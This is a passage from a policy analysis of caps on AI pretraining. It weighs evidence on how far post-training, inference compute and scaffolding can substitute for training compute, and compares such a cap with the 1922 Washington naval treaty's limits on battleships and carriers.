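Kaplan chose these examples to support his argument, and the index belongs to his company. However, Epoch AI's public index gives similar scores of 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, with a 90 per cent range of 145.3 to 148.5 for o3. Anthropic's score for o3 is just above that range, but a 2-point difference would not change the conclusion about a 22-point gain.

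A harder problem is that o1 and o3 also use far more computation to answer a question than GPT-4o does. Epoch AI notes, in a study of whether progress has accelerated, that developers adopted heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written reasoning within the same few months. The scores alone therefore don't show how much each contributed. This hardly matters for a cap on pretraining loss, which would restrict none of them. It matters more for a law that counts training FLOP, because the count would include the reinforcement learning but not the computation used for longer answers.

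The gains are also uneven. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits. A model may therefore improve a lot on the kinds of task it practised and much less on others, and a single index score does not show that difference.

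If reinforcement learning caused the faster progress, each company should have sped up when it began using the method on a large scale. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds such a pattern in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping its researchers, but nostalgebraist asks whether the same shift to reinforcement learning caused it, a year later. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because coding agents were also improving in late 2025.

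### Progress at a fixed loss

Kaplan's pairs show that large gains are possible, but a few chosen models can't establish a usual rate. The best estimate comes from Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, based on his work at the research group Aether and published on 30 November 2026.

Ivanov studied every reasoning model that had a score on Epoch AI's index and a pretrained version he could download, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on his machine. The 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured each pretrained model's loss on recent text that none of the models could have seen in training, and adjusted the losses for differences in how the models split text into tokens.

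He then fitted an equation of the form

score = a + b × pretraining loss + c × release date.

The number c is the yearly gain among models with the same loss. Ivanov could separate this gain from the effect of lower loss because the models varied widely in size, and a small recent model can predict text about as well as a larger, older one. The equation accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores.

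Scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent range 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same period, the best score among open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year (90 per cent range 11.6 to 14.9). The first rate is 52 per cent of the second, and Ivanov puts the range for that share at 35 to 75 per cent.

The table applies these rates to a gain of 20 points, slightly less than the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

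| Rate of progress | Points a year | Years to gain 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| Fixed loss, central estimate | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Fixed loss, high estimate | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| Fixed loss, low estimate | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The central estimate is that stopping improvements in pretraining loss would delay the 20-point gain by about 1.4 years, with a range from about eight months to more than two and a half years. Even the shortest delay could give regulators useful time to develop better ways of monitoring models.

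Ivanov tried several other versions of the analysis. Restricting the sample to one developer's models sometimes changed the estimate more, but 52 per cent stayed within the margin of error each time.

The comparison is imperfect because the 6.9-point figure covers all 19 models, including small ones that were never near the top, while the 13.3-point figure covers only the record-holders. The best developers may improve their post-training faster than the rest, in which case 52 per cent would be too low for them.

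The release date in his equation also stands for everything besides the loss that improved over time. That includes more reinforcement learning, better practice tasks and longer reasoning, but also training on a stronger model's answers. A small company can do this with a leading company's model and gain abilities that its own pretraining would not have supported. If a cap held back the leading models too, the small company would have less to copy.

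### What a real cap could change

Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his results carry over to the leading companies. He is unsure whether they do, especially under a cap, when post-training and inference compute would be the only ways left to improve. "At most" is too strong, because his models come from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining, and a cap would change their priorities and the resources available to them.

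Progress at a fixed loss could speed up, because companies would have less reason to put researchers and computers into pretraining and could move them to reinforcement learning. They would also have a stronger reason to look for tasks that teach more general skills. Cursor's 20-fold increase suggests a company can expand reinforcement learning quickly without a new pretrained model. OpenAI's early gains were also faster than Ivanov's average. Between o1 and o3, both reasoning models, OpenAI's score rose 6.5 points in four months on Anthropic's index and 4.4 on Epoch AI's.

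Progress could also slow down. OpenAI began large-scale reinforcement learning from a low level, so its first increases used little computation compared with a full pretraining run, but repeated tenfold increases soon become expensive. The tasks would also get harder. Once a model can solve everything it was close to solving, it fails all eight attempts at most of the remaining tasks and learns nothing from them. A company can normally get past this by pretraining a better model, but a cap would rule that out.

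Ivanov's equation can't account for this, since it assumes that a year of post-training adds the same number of points at every level of loss. If a better pretrained model learns more from reinforcement learning, some of the 6.9 points a year came from starting with better models. Under a cap, the yearly gain would then shrink over time.

The closest thing to a test of a cap is OpenAI's experience before 2026. For about two years the company failed to scale up its pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5, and kept building on a pretrained model from 2024. It still took the lead over its competitors for much of that time, according to nostalgebraist's reading of the index. So a company can move ahead for a year or more with almost no improvement in the loss of its main models. But OpenAI never stopped working on pretraining, so it freed fewer people for other work than a cap would have. The period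 was also too short to show whether the gains would have run out.

OpenAI returned to pretraining as soon as it had fixed its problems there, which suggests that its researchers expected more from combining pretraining and post-training than from post-training alone. The US Navy had similarly found that it could fit only so much into the small carrier *Ranger*, and asked for bigger ships.

### Pretraining speeds up again

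OpenAI's return to pretraining is clear from the losses that Pachocki published. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. No cap was in force, so companies moved towards post-training and then back towards pretraining for their own reasons.

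The factor of seven depends on how the lines are drawn, so METR also gives a range of four to ten. The second, steeper line covers less than a year. It excludes OpenAI's newest internal model, which appears on the chart, so it does not depend on an unreleased system.

It may also describe a recovery more than a new normal rate. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had two years of unused research to apply once its large pretraining runs started working. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly described the pretrained model of about March 2026, code-named Spud. OpenAI could then train larger models in quick succession because it already had more computers than its earlier runs used. On this account, the loss would fall more slowly again once the backlog was gone. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

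Anthropic's loss curve gives this explanation some support. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Before 2026, Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. One would expect this pattern if part of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) explains that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, so they cannot show which company is ahead.

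Other doubts concern the measurement itself. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer method uses fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the loss would have looked worse than it should from 2024 on. That would hide some earlier progress and make the later fall seem steeper. The test set is also small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

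Changes in training data also make losses harder to compare, because a model predicts a text better if it has trained on similar ones. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models on multiple-choice tests instead of by their loss on a fixed set of text. They trained small models with different combinations of the methods and data publicly available in each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Training each model took at most 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, so the proportions may differ for large models. But if data matter this much at OpenAI too, some of the fall in its models' loss could come from training on code that resembles OpenAI's own.

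Most puzzlingly, neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a matching break in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem. Improvement in that skill could have kept scores rising before 2026, while the loss barely moved, and pretraining could have contributed more of the gain since then. Techkoll reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its full reports.

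If the METR researchers are right, the steady rise in scores is weak evidence that companies can substitute post-training for pretraining, since progress continued at a similar pace whether post-training or pretraining was improving faster. But post-training could equally have been running out of easy gains by 2026, with better pretraining arriving in time to keep scores on trend. In that case, a cap on pretraining would have slowed progress markedly. To tell which explanation is right, we would need scores for new models that OpenAI had post-trained from its old pretrained model, and the company has not published any for 2026.

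How much a cap achieved would therefore depend on when it was imposed. In early 2025, a ban on models with a lower pretraining loss than GPT-4o would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored higher. By late 2026, a cap at OpenAI's current loss would stop improvements that the company was making every few months. It would also apply to models that had already benefited from two years of progress in reinforcement learning, and whose developers knew much better how to continue that progress.

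## How far can inference compute and scaffolding replace training compute?

On many tasks, a developer can make up for a tenfold cut in training computation by using ten to a hundred times more computation on each answer. This usually stops working beyond about a hundredfold cut in training, though it can go further where a computer can check the answers easily. The developer also has to repeat the extra computation for every answer, but trains the model only once. A cap on training would therefore shift effort to inference mainly for a small number of valuable tasks, and much less for everyday use.

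### Five ways to use more computation on an answer

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a reasoning model work for longer before it answers. This needs no outside check, but a model that cannot recognise its own errors may just take longer to reach the same wrong answer.

A developer can also have the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

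1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, and 99 per cent in 4,600. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) reports that the share of problems with at least one correct answer often rises by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in attempts, up to a total increase of 10,000-fold.

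That measure counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which attempt was right. For a program with tests, or a proof that software can verify, finding the right one takes almost no effort. For an essay or a business plan, the developer may have to use another model as a judge. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, show that with a poor enough judge, extra attempts eventually make the chosen answer worse, because the judge has more chances to prefer a wrong one. They derived this in a simplified mathematical model and saw a similar pattern with small language models.

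With search, the software scores solutions before they are finished, continues the promising ones and drops the rest, so it needs a way to judge partial answers. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which looked ahead through thousands of possible moves. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives its rating as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

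Tools and memory let a model run code, look things up and keep notes. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on a long job the scaffolding may replace earlier text with a summary. Tools also often provide a check that would otherwise be missing, since running a program shows whether it crashes.

In a team of agents, a lead agent divides a job among copies that work at the same time. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes this feature in Anthropic's programming tool, where the agents can research, debug and build, but gives no measurements of how much it helps. A team doesn't strictly need answers that a computer can check, but somebody still has to judge the parts and fit them together.

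### What larger budgets gained in 2026

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that more inference compute does not always improve results, and that the gains depend on the task and on how the software searches for or checks answers. The UK AI Security Institute measured this variation in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers gave the models far more tokens than usual, summarised earlier work when it grew too long, and allowed up to 999 submissions per task. The fourth column is calculated by division.

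| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Increase | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
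| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

The small gains in the two software tests are weak evidence about the effect of extra inference compute, because the usual budgets were already large and the experiment barely raised them. The HealthBench result is more informative, since using 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

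Feedback on whether answers were right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the model resubmit added 25.2 points when the software told it whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. Someone with an open question usually cannot provide that feedback. Even 9.3 points is a generous estimate, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

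An attacker can check immediately whether a break-in worked. The institute also had results for ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. A regulator who tested these models with a small token budget would underestimate them.

The study compared one long attempt with several shorter, independent attempts that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens worked best on the medical and expert-knowledge questions, and worst on tasks in a computer environment that changes while the model works. This suggests that adding copies of a model won't help much on such tasks unless the copies coordinate, though the study did not test teams of cooperating agents.

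Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, and on FrontierMath the two oldest models stopped improving sooner. Better training therefore makes extra inference more useful. It can also replace some inference. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* reports that the model at lower effort often matched or beat earlier models at their highest effort.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

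In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how much training compute each method could replace. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their results as powers of ten, which the table converts to multiples. Each row shows the largest trade they thought possible.

| Method | Training compute saved | Extra inference needed |
|---|---|---|
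| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times |
| Tree search, as in AlphaGo Zero | 40 times | 40 times |

As a rule of thumb, they expected each method to cut training compute by about a factor of ten in exchange for increasing inference compute by somewhat more than a factor of ten. They made these estimates before reasoning models existed, and could not give a figure for written reasoning.

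In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) used the estimates to advise regulators. They wrote that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually allows about 100 times less training compute, after which performance tends to level off. For mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute could reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They recommended that a model's official compute total include the training compute that extra inference replaces.

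Their illustration shows how hard that would be to apply. They take a model trained on 10^24 FLOP and raise its inference from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP per request, which they call a thousandfold increase, although it is 10,000-fold. The starting figure is also too low. A model of that size has roughly 100 billion parameters and uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so 10^11 FLOP is enough for only about one token. A 1,000-token answer would take about 10^14 FLOP, so 10^15 would be only a tenfold increase, and the model might not cross the threshold. Regulators would have to agree on what a normal answer is before they could say how much inference is extra.

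A test on newer models gives a similar exchange rate. The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, an AI safety research institute, has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a project for a fellowship there, examined whether inference would undermine such a ban. On a test of advanced science questions, models trained on about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that models trained on 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300 tokens. The paper reports this difference in tokens as 1.4 powers of ten, or a factor of 25, but its token counts give a factor of 14.

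Counting tokens probably also overstates the extra inference compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Models are usually scaled so that one trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third as many parameters. Generating 14 times as many tokens with the smaller model would then take only about 4.5 times as much compute. None of these factors is precise, because the training figures for many commercial models are estimates.

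The rate also varies with the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI open-weight models released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much training and scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. On an easier test of tool use, the smaller model gained more. Extra inference therefore seems to replace training less well on hard problems, where a developer would most want it to. In Halder and Pehlevan's mathematical model, the advantage of inference over training also shrinks as the task gets harder.

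### When the saving runs out

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a company could match the performance of a model trained on 10^26 FLOP with one trained on 10^24 by using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute on each answer. This would save 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in training, or 99% of the larger run.

Suppose also that an ordinary answer takes 10^15 FLOP. This follows from the round numbers that Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses for a model like GPT-4, which are a trillion parameters and 1,000 tokens per answer. The saving is gone when

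number of answers = training compute saved ÷ extra inference per answer.

| Inference on each answer | Extra FLOP per answer | Answers that use up the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times more | about 10^17 | about 1 billion |
| 1,000 times more | about 10^18 | about 100 million |

A popular service would quickly use up the compute saved on training. Sam Altman once said that OpenAI generated around 100 billion tokens a day, a figure that Epoch AI quotes. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 100 million ordinary answers a day, so the saving would last between one and ten days. But a research group with a million hard problems could use 1,000 times the ordinary inference compute on each for about 10^24 FLOP in total, a hundredth of what it saved on training.

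The example somewhat understates the case for the smaller model, whose ordinary answers would take less compute than the larger model's. If it had a tenth as many parameters, the saving would be used up after about 1 to 10 billion answers. A popular service would produce that many in ten to a hundred days, which is still a short time.

Heavy use of a model normally gives a company reason to shift computation back towards training. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of computation on training and 100 on inference. If a tenfold increase in one can replace a tenfold increase in the other, the company could use 10 units on each and get the same performance with 20 units instead of 101. A cap on training would prevent this shift, so companies would have to pay for the extra inference or accept weaker answers.

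Past the break-even point, replacing training compute with inference no longer saves computation, but a company under a cap on training compute might still do it. It could not get a stronger model at any price, so it might use 1,000 times more inference wherever the answer was worth the cost.

The cost of the extra inference also falls over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's price per token was higher, so the cost fell by a factor of three over those eight months. Ruiloba Portilla finds a much faster fall of 73-fold a year on a different index, but his other methods give figures from 27 to 32,000,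 so the rate is very uncertain.

Part of the fall comes from better hardware and software, which would keep improving under a cap on training. Another part comes from training small models on stronger models' answers, and that part would probably slow.

Developers can also plan for heavy inference before they train. For a fixed amount of inference compute, a model with half as many parameters can make twice as many attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) therefore favours training a smaller model on more text than would be best for a single attempt. Companies are already moving in this direction, and Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by about 42 per cent a year relative to the size that makes the best use of their training compute. A company under a cap on training FLOP could train smaller models on more text without using any more of its allowance.

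### Ord's argument about thresholds

Thresholds like those in Europe and California assume that a model below the line will be less capable than one above it. Early in 2025 Toby Ord argued that inference could break this link. He offered a rule of thumb for how capable a model becomes:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pretraining + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra inference.

If each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth a 10^0.7-fold increase in training compute, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference would be about as capable as one trained on 10^26.8 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), or close to 10^27. Its official compute total would still be a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's.

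Ord expected the danger to come first from people who used enormous amounts of inference on a few important tasks. If inference compute per answer rose 100,000-fold, each answer in the earlier example would take 10^20 FLOP. A thousand such answers would take 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what it took to train the 10^24 FLOP model.

He also named the main limit on his argument, which is that many methods stop improving however much computation they get. Raising that ceiling takes substantial research, but researchers were already raising it when he wrote. OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

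By October 2025 Ord was more cautious. He wrote that inference "complicates" thresholds but is not necessarily a reason to abandon them, because models above the threshold can use extra inference too and will probably remain the most capable. This is a fair defence of a threshold, but it doesn't support a cap in the same way, because nobody could train the larger models under a cap. The most capable systems would then be the permitted models with the most inference and the best scaffolding.

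Later data support Ord's point about ceilings. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every half-year period he examined, although newer models could usually use more tokens. He did not study repeated attempts with a checker, where Villalobos and Atkinson had found the largest savings. His results therefore weaken Ord's example for ordinary reasoning, but it may still hold for programming, formal mathematics and hacking.

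*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives another reason to expect the gains from extra inference to flatten. If extra inference acts like a multiplier on training compute, it should have the same diminishing returns as training. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* also describes the trade between training and inference compute as limited, often to a few orders of magnitude.

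Companies will have plenty of inference compute to reach those limits. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### What a scaffold can do that the same model cannot learn

If developers could train a model to do everything its scaffolding does, they could stop paying for the extra model calls. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested this by putting a small model inside a scaffold, recording the combined system's behavior, and training a model of the same size to reproduce that behavior without the scaffold.

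In the main test on competition mathematics, the scaffold had a model with 1.7 billion parameters write many separate solutions and then combine them in stages. This took 85 calls to the model and solved 43.6 per cent of the problems. When the same model was trained on the transcripts and run only once, its score levelled off near 36 per cent. Letting the training adjust more of the model's parameters added only 2.2 points, but using a model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

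They found similar gaps in two simpler tasks, matching brackets and a puzzle about pushing a box through a maze. A larger model closed the gaps, as did a simpler scaffold on some of the bracket problems, but more data, longer training and different formats for the records did not. In an arithmetic task, a model that wrote a longer chain of reasoning eventually did better than one that wrote a shorter chain and had a scaffold.

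Their explanation comes from the theory of computation. The problem is to find out whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way roads. The model only has to determine whether a road leads from one given point to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached, queries the model about the roads out of each, and continues until it reaches the destination or runs out of points. Each query is trivial, but the list and the repetition let the system solve the problem for maps of any size.

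A model that answers in one pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps. Gai and colleagues prove that, if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, such a model cannot solve every map, even with a short chain of reasoning.

The proof concerns the hardest possible maps and allows only very short reasoning. Current models can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, and with enough written reasoning a model can keep its own list of places visited, so the proof does not show that large models will always need a scaffold. It does show that repeated calls can add problem-solving ability to a model of fixed size, beyond helping it recall what it already knows. A cap on training would not remove that ability, although a larger model might not have needed the scaffold.

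### Turning answers into training data

A company can recover some of the cost of inference by training on the results. It has a model work on problems at length, keeps the answers that pass a check, and trains the next model to produce them more directly, which makes each later answer cheaper. According to reports that Ord cites, OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on many runs of o1.

The company can repeat the cycle. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, starting with only the rules of Go. Search made the program play better than its neural network could alone, training taught the network to choose those better moves without search, and the improved network then made search more effective. After 36 hours, the program surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and it was still improving weeks later.

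The cycle is harder to run with language models, because few tasks have a result as clear as winning a game. When Ord revised his argument in October 2025, he had not yet seen a company make the full cycle work for language models. He listed several ways it could fail, including that each round might need a larger model than the last. This problem appeared on a small scale in the scaffold experiments, where a model of the same size could not learn to do everything its scaffold had achieved. If large models behave the same way, a cap that kept them from growing would also limit how much the cycle could improve them.

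Whether a legal limit would cover the cycle depends on what it counts. The European Union's total would include the inference compute, because it covers generating synthetic training data. A cap on pretraining loss would reflect the improvement only if the company used the new data in pretraining rather than saving it for post-training.

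## Where does the naval comparison hold, and where does it fail?

The naval case helps explain why governments limit an input they can count and why effort then moves elsewhere, but it is a poor guide to how much power the redirected effort will produce. Carriers could work without battleships, whereas post-training and inference compute both need a pretrained model, so a cap on pretraining would also hold back the alternatives to some degree. Other differences make a shift easier in AI than it was at sea.

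### How writers have used the treaty

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from an American think tank, uses the Washington treaty as a warning about withdrawal. In its account, Japan left in 1934 and built the ships it wanted, while the other members had spent years planning their navies around limits Japan no longer accepted. R Street therefore advises the United States to talk to China about AI but not to sign binding limits.

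The story is less one-sided when the dates are included. The Washington limits ended for every signatory on the same day, and by the end of 1940 the United States had begun building twice as many new battleships as Japan. But a Japanese government document of September 1941, quoted by Costlow, supports R Street's point about temporary advantages. It warned that the US Navy would surpass Japan's "after next autumn" and that waiting would make a war harder to fight.

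The idea that limits move competition elsewhere is common in writing about arms control. Costlow makes it one of his five lessons and suggests that New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, may have shifted Russian effort to intermediate-range missiles. That example fits the idea poorly, because Russia was breaking a separate treaty on those missiles rather than using a gap in the law. The Texas Public Policy Foundation presents the rise of the carrier as a case of regulation doing the opposite of what lawmakers intended. This goes too far, because the naval treaty also capped carriers, and its members resumed building battleships once the caps ended.

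The battleship-to-carrier argument also appears in an online discussion about pausing AI. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, asked whether any technology had leapt ahead after a pause because something it depended on had kept improving in the meantime, and concluded that none had. One commenter offered the naval treaties as a counterexample. Navies built few ships in those years, but aircraft kept getting better, and by the commenter's count the American carrier force then grew about eightfold during the war.

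The same commenter predicted that under a FLOP limit on AI models, developers would connect 10 to 100 models, each below the limit. The commenter thought these combined systems might do some jobs, such as factory work, almost as well as one larger model.

Heninger found the naval tonnage data too unreliable to use, and he thought that the size of a navy depended mostly on the international situation. Another commenter replied that the carrier fleet grew because of the war, and that carrier aircraft sank only two battleships at sea. These are good objections to the claim that the treaty's limits led to a sudden jump in naval power later. They weaken the prediction about AI much less, because it depends on whether a group of permitted models can do the work of a forbidden one.

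### Counting ships and counting computation

The defence website 19FortyFive describes battleships as "easy to define and hard to hide". *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes a similar case about the computation used to train AI. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and an agreement could require their operators to produce logs of how they used the machines.

R Street disagrees and writes that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". It argues that parameter count is a poor guide to a model's capability, and that nobody can tell a research programme that obeys a treaty from one that breaks it. The first point is true, but the measures governments and companies use or propose are FLOP and pretraining loss, not parameter count. The second is more serious, particularly for post-training and scaffolding, where much of the work looks like ordinary software development.

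Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that counting and capping AI as if it were a weapon is a category error. The same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote this part of their article.) They say that computing time, model weights and engineering talent are poorly suited to inspections or ceilings. Yet they also want strict export controls on chips, which require tracking where the chips go. A limit on training would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

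Training compute is therefore fairly similar to tonnage, and pretraining loss is less so, because each company measures it on its own private code. The similarity also makes a cap more likely to shift effort elsewhere, since governments that cap what they can count will tend to leave everything else open.

### What happens to the freed resources

The Washington treaty left navies with shipyards, trained designers and half-finished hulls. Turning a hull into a carrier took years and cost most of what a new ship would. A cap on pretraining would leave companies with chips that need no conversion, since the chips that train a model can also run it. Ord points out that companies already make this switch when training ends. Researchers would take longer to redirect, but many companies already have large post-training teams for them to join.

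Companies also have a stronger reason than navies had to use the resources a cap frees. A battleship earned no money, so when the treaty stopped construction, Congress could spend less, and for several years it did. An AI company may lose customers if a competitor's models improve faster, and its investors have paid for chips that lose value while idle. This commercial pressure and the ease of the switch make displacement more likely in AI than it was in the American navy of the 1920s.

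Chips are also easier than ships to return to their earlier use. Once the limits ended, the US Navy could not sensibly have turned *Saratoga* back into a battlecruiser, and a new battleship took years to build. A country that left an AI agreement could switch chips from answering questions to training a bigger model much sooner, if it had enough of them in one place. R Street's warning about withdrawal, which it draws from the naval case, is therefore more worrying for AI.

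### Replacing the limited input or building on it

Once navies knew how to build and operate carriers, a cap on battleships did not limit how good a carrier could be. Navies had to split their budgets between the two, but a carrier's aircraft would have flown just as far if its navy had owned no battleships. Two of the first American carriers used battlecruiser hulls, but later carriers did not need them.

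Post-training and inference compute improve a model that somebody has already pretrained. Ord's rule of thumb, which counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining, shows why this matters. Suppose that a law stops pretraining at 10^25 FLOP, and that extra inference stops helping at 10,000 times the usual amount. The best system would perform like a model pretrained on

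10^(25 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^27.8 FLOP.

If the law capped pretraining at 10^24 instead, the best system would perform like a model pretrained on 10^26.8. Cutting the pretraining limit tenfold lowers the ceiling for the whole system tenfold, even though the law does not cover inference. By contrast, a tenfold cut in the battleship allowance would not have reduced the number of aircraft on carriers.

The real effect could be larger, because on hard tasks weaker models tend to gain less from extra inference and reinforcement learning. A cap on pretraining could therefore lower a model's starting point and also reduce how much these methods improve it.

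The best reply is that a system could become dangerous well before it reached the limit set by its pretrained model. Nobody knows how high that limit is, and OpenAI's models improved for about two years with little change in pretraining loss.

The effect of a cap also depends on what it limits. A cap on loss would hold the pretrained model at roughly the same quality, while a cap on FLOP would let it improve as better methods get more out of the same computation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the MIRI proposal to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what they estimate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. They expect that models under the ban could still become more capable through better algorithms and software, so they would also restrict some research.

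If companies moved their effort in response to a cap, dependence on pretraining would therefore make the move less likely to replace everything the cap took away, particularly over several years. It would not make companies less likely to move, because they would have few other places to put their effort.

The commenter's network of smaller models is a partial exception. If 100 models were each trained with 10^26 FLOP, the system would use 10^28 FLOP of training compute in total without any one model exceeding the limit. This is closer to building many cruisers instead of one battleship. Whether it works depends on the job, since a hundred specialized models might run a factory well but still fail together at a proof that none of them can do alone.

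### How new the alternative is

In 1922 carriers were so new that the treaty classed all the existing ones as experimental. The delegates could not have known how far aircraft would fly by 1941 or what they could sink. Europe set its training-compute threshold at a similar moment. The AI Act became law in 2024, the year OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model.

If governments agreed a cap in 2027, it would come much later in the development of the alternative than the naval cap did. Companies have already spent more than two years learning to use reinforcement learning and inference on a large scale. A closer naval parallel would be a battleship cap imposed in 1941, when Japan and the United States already had fast carriers, modern aircraft and experienced crews. The shift would be faster because nobody would have to spend a decade working out how to use the alternative, and regulators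 would have less excuse for being surprised by it. But companies have probably already taken some of the easiest gains, so the first years under a cap might bring smaller gains than the first years of reasoning models did.

### Carriers had a cap of their own

Both battleships and carriers were capped, although the simple version of the naval story treats carriers as unlimited. Cruisers and submarines are better examples of ships with no limit on total tonnage, at least until 1930.

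The treaty did not restrict aircraft. Torpedo planes gained range and speed for two decades without requiring larger carriers. Scaffolding and inference compute resemble the aircraft more than the carrier, because they add to what a limited model can do and developers can improve them without changing the model. The comparison also holds for their dependence on pretraining, since a small ship could not operate every kind of aircraft, and *Ranger* had to do without torpedo planes.

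A limit on loss alone would be more likely to shift AI development to other methods than the Washington treaty was to shift naval power to other ships, because it would leave all of post-training unrestricted. A cap on total training FLOP would be closer to the treaty. It would count reinforcement learning along with pretraining, much as the treaty limited carrier tonnage as well as battleship tonnage, but would leave inference after release unlimited.

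### Limits on size without limits on number

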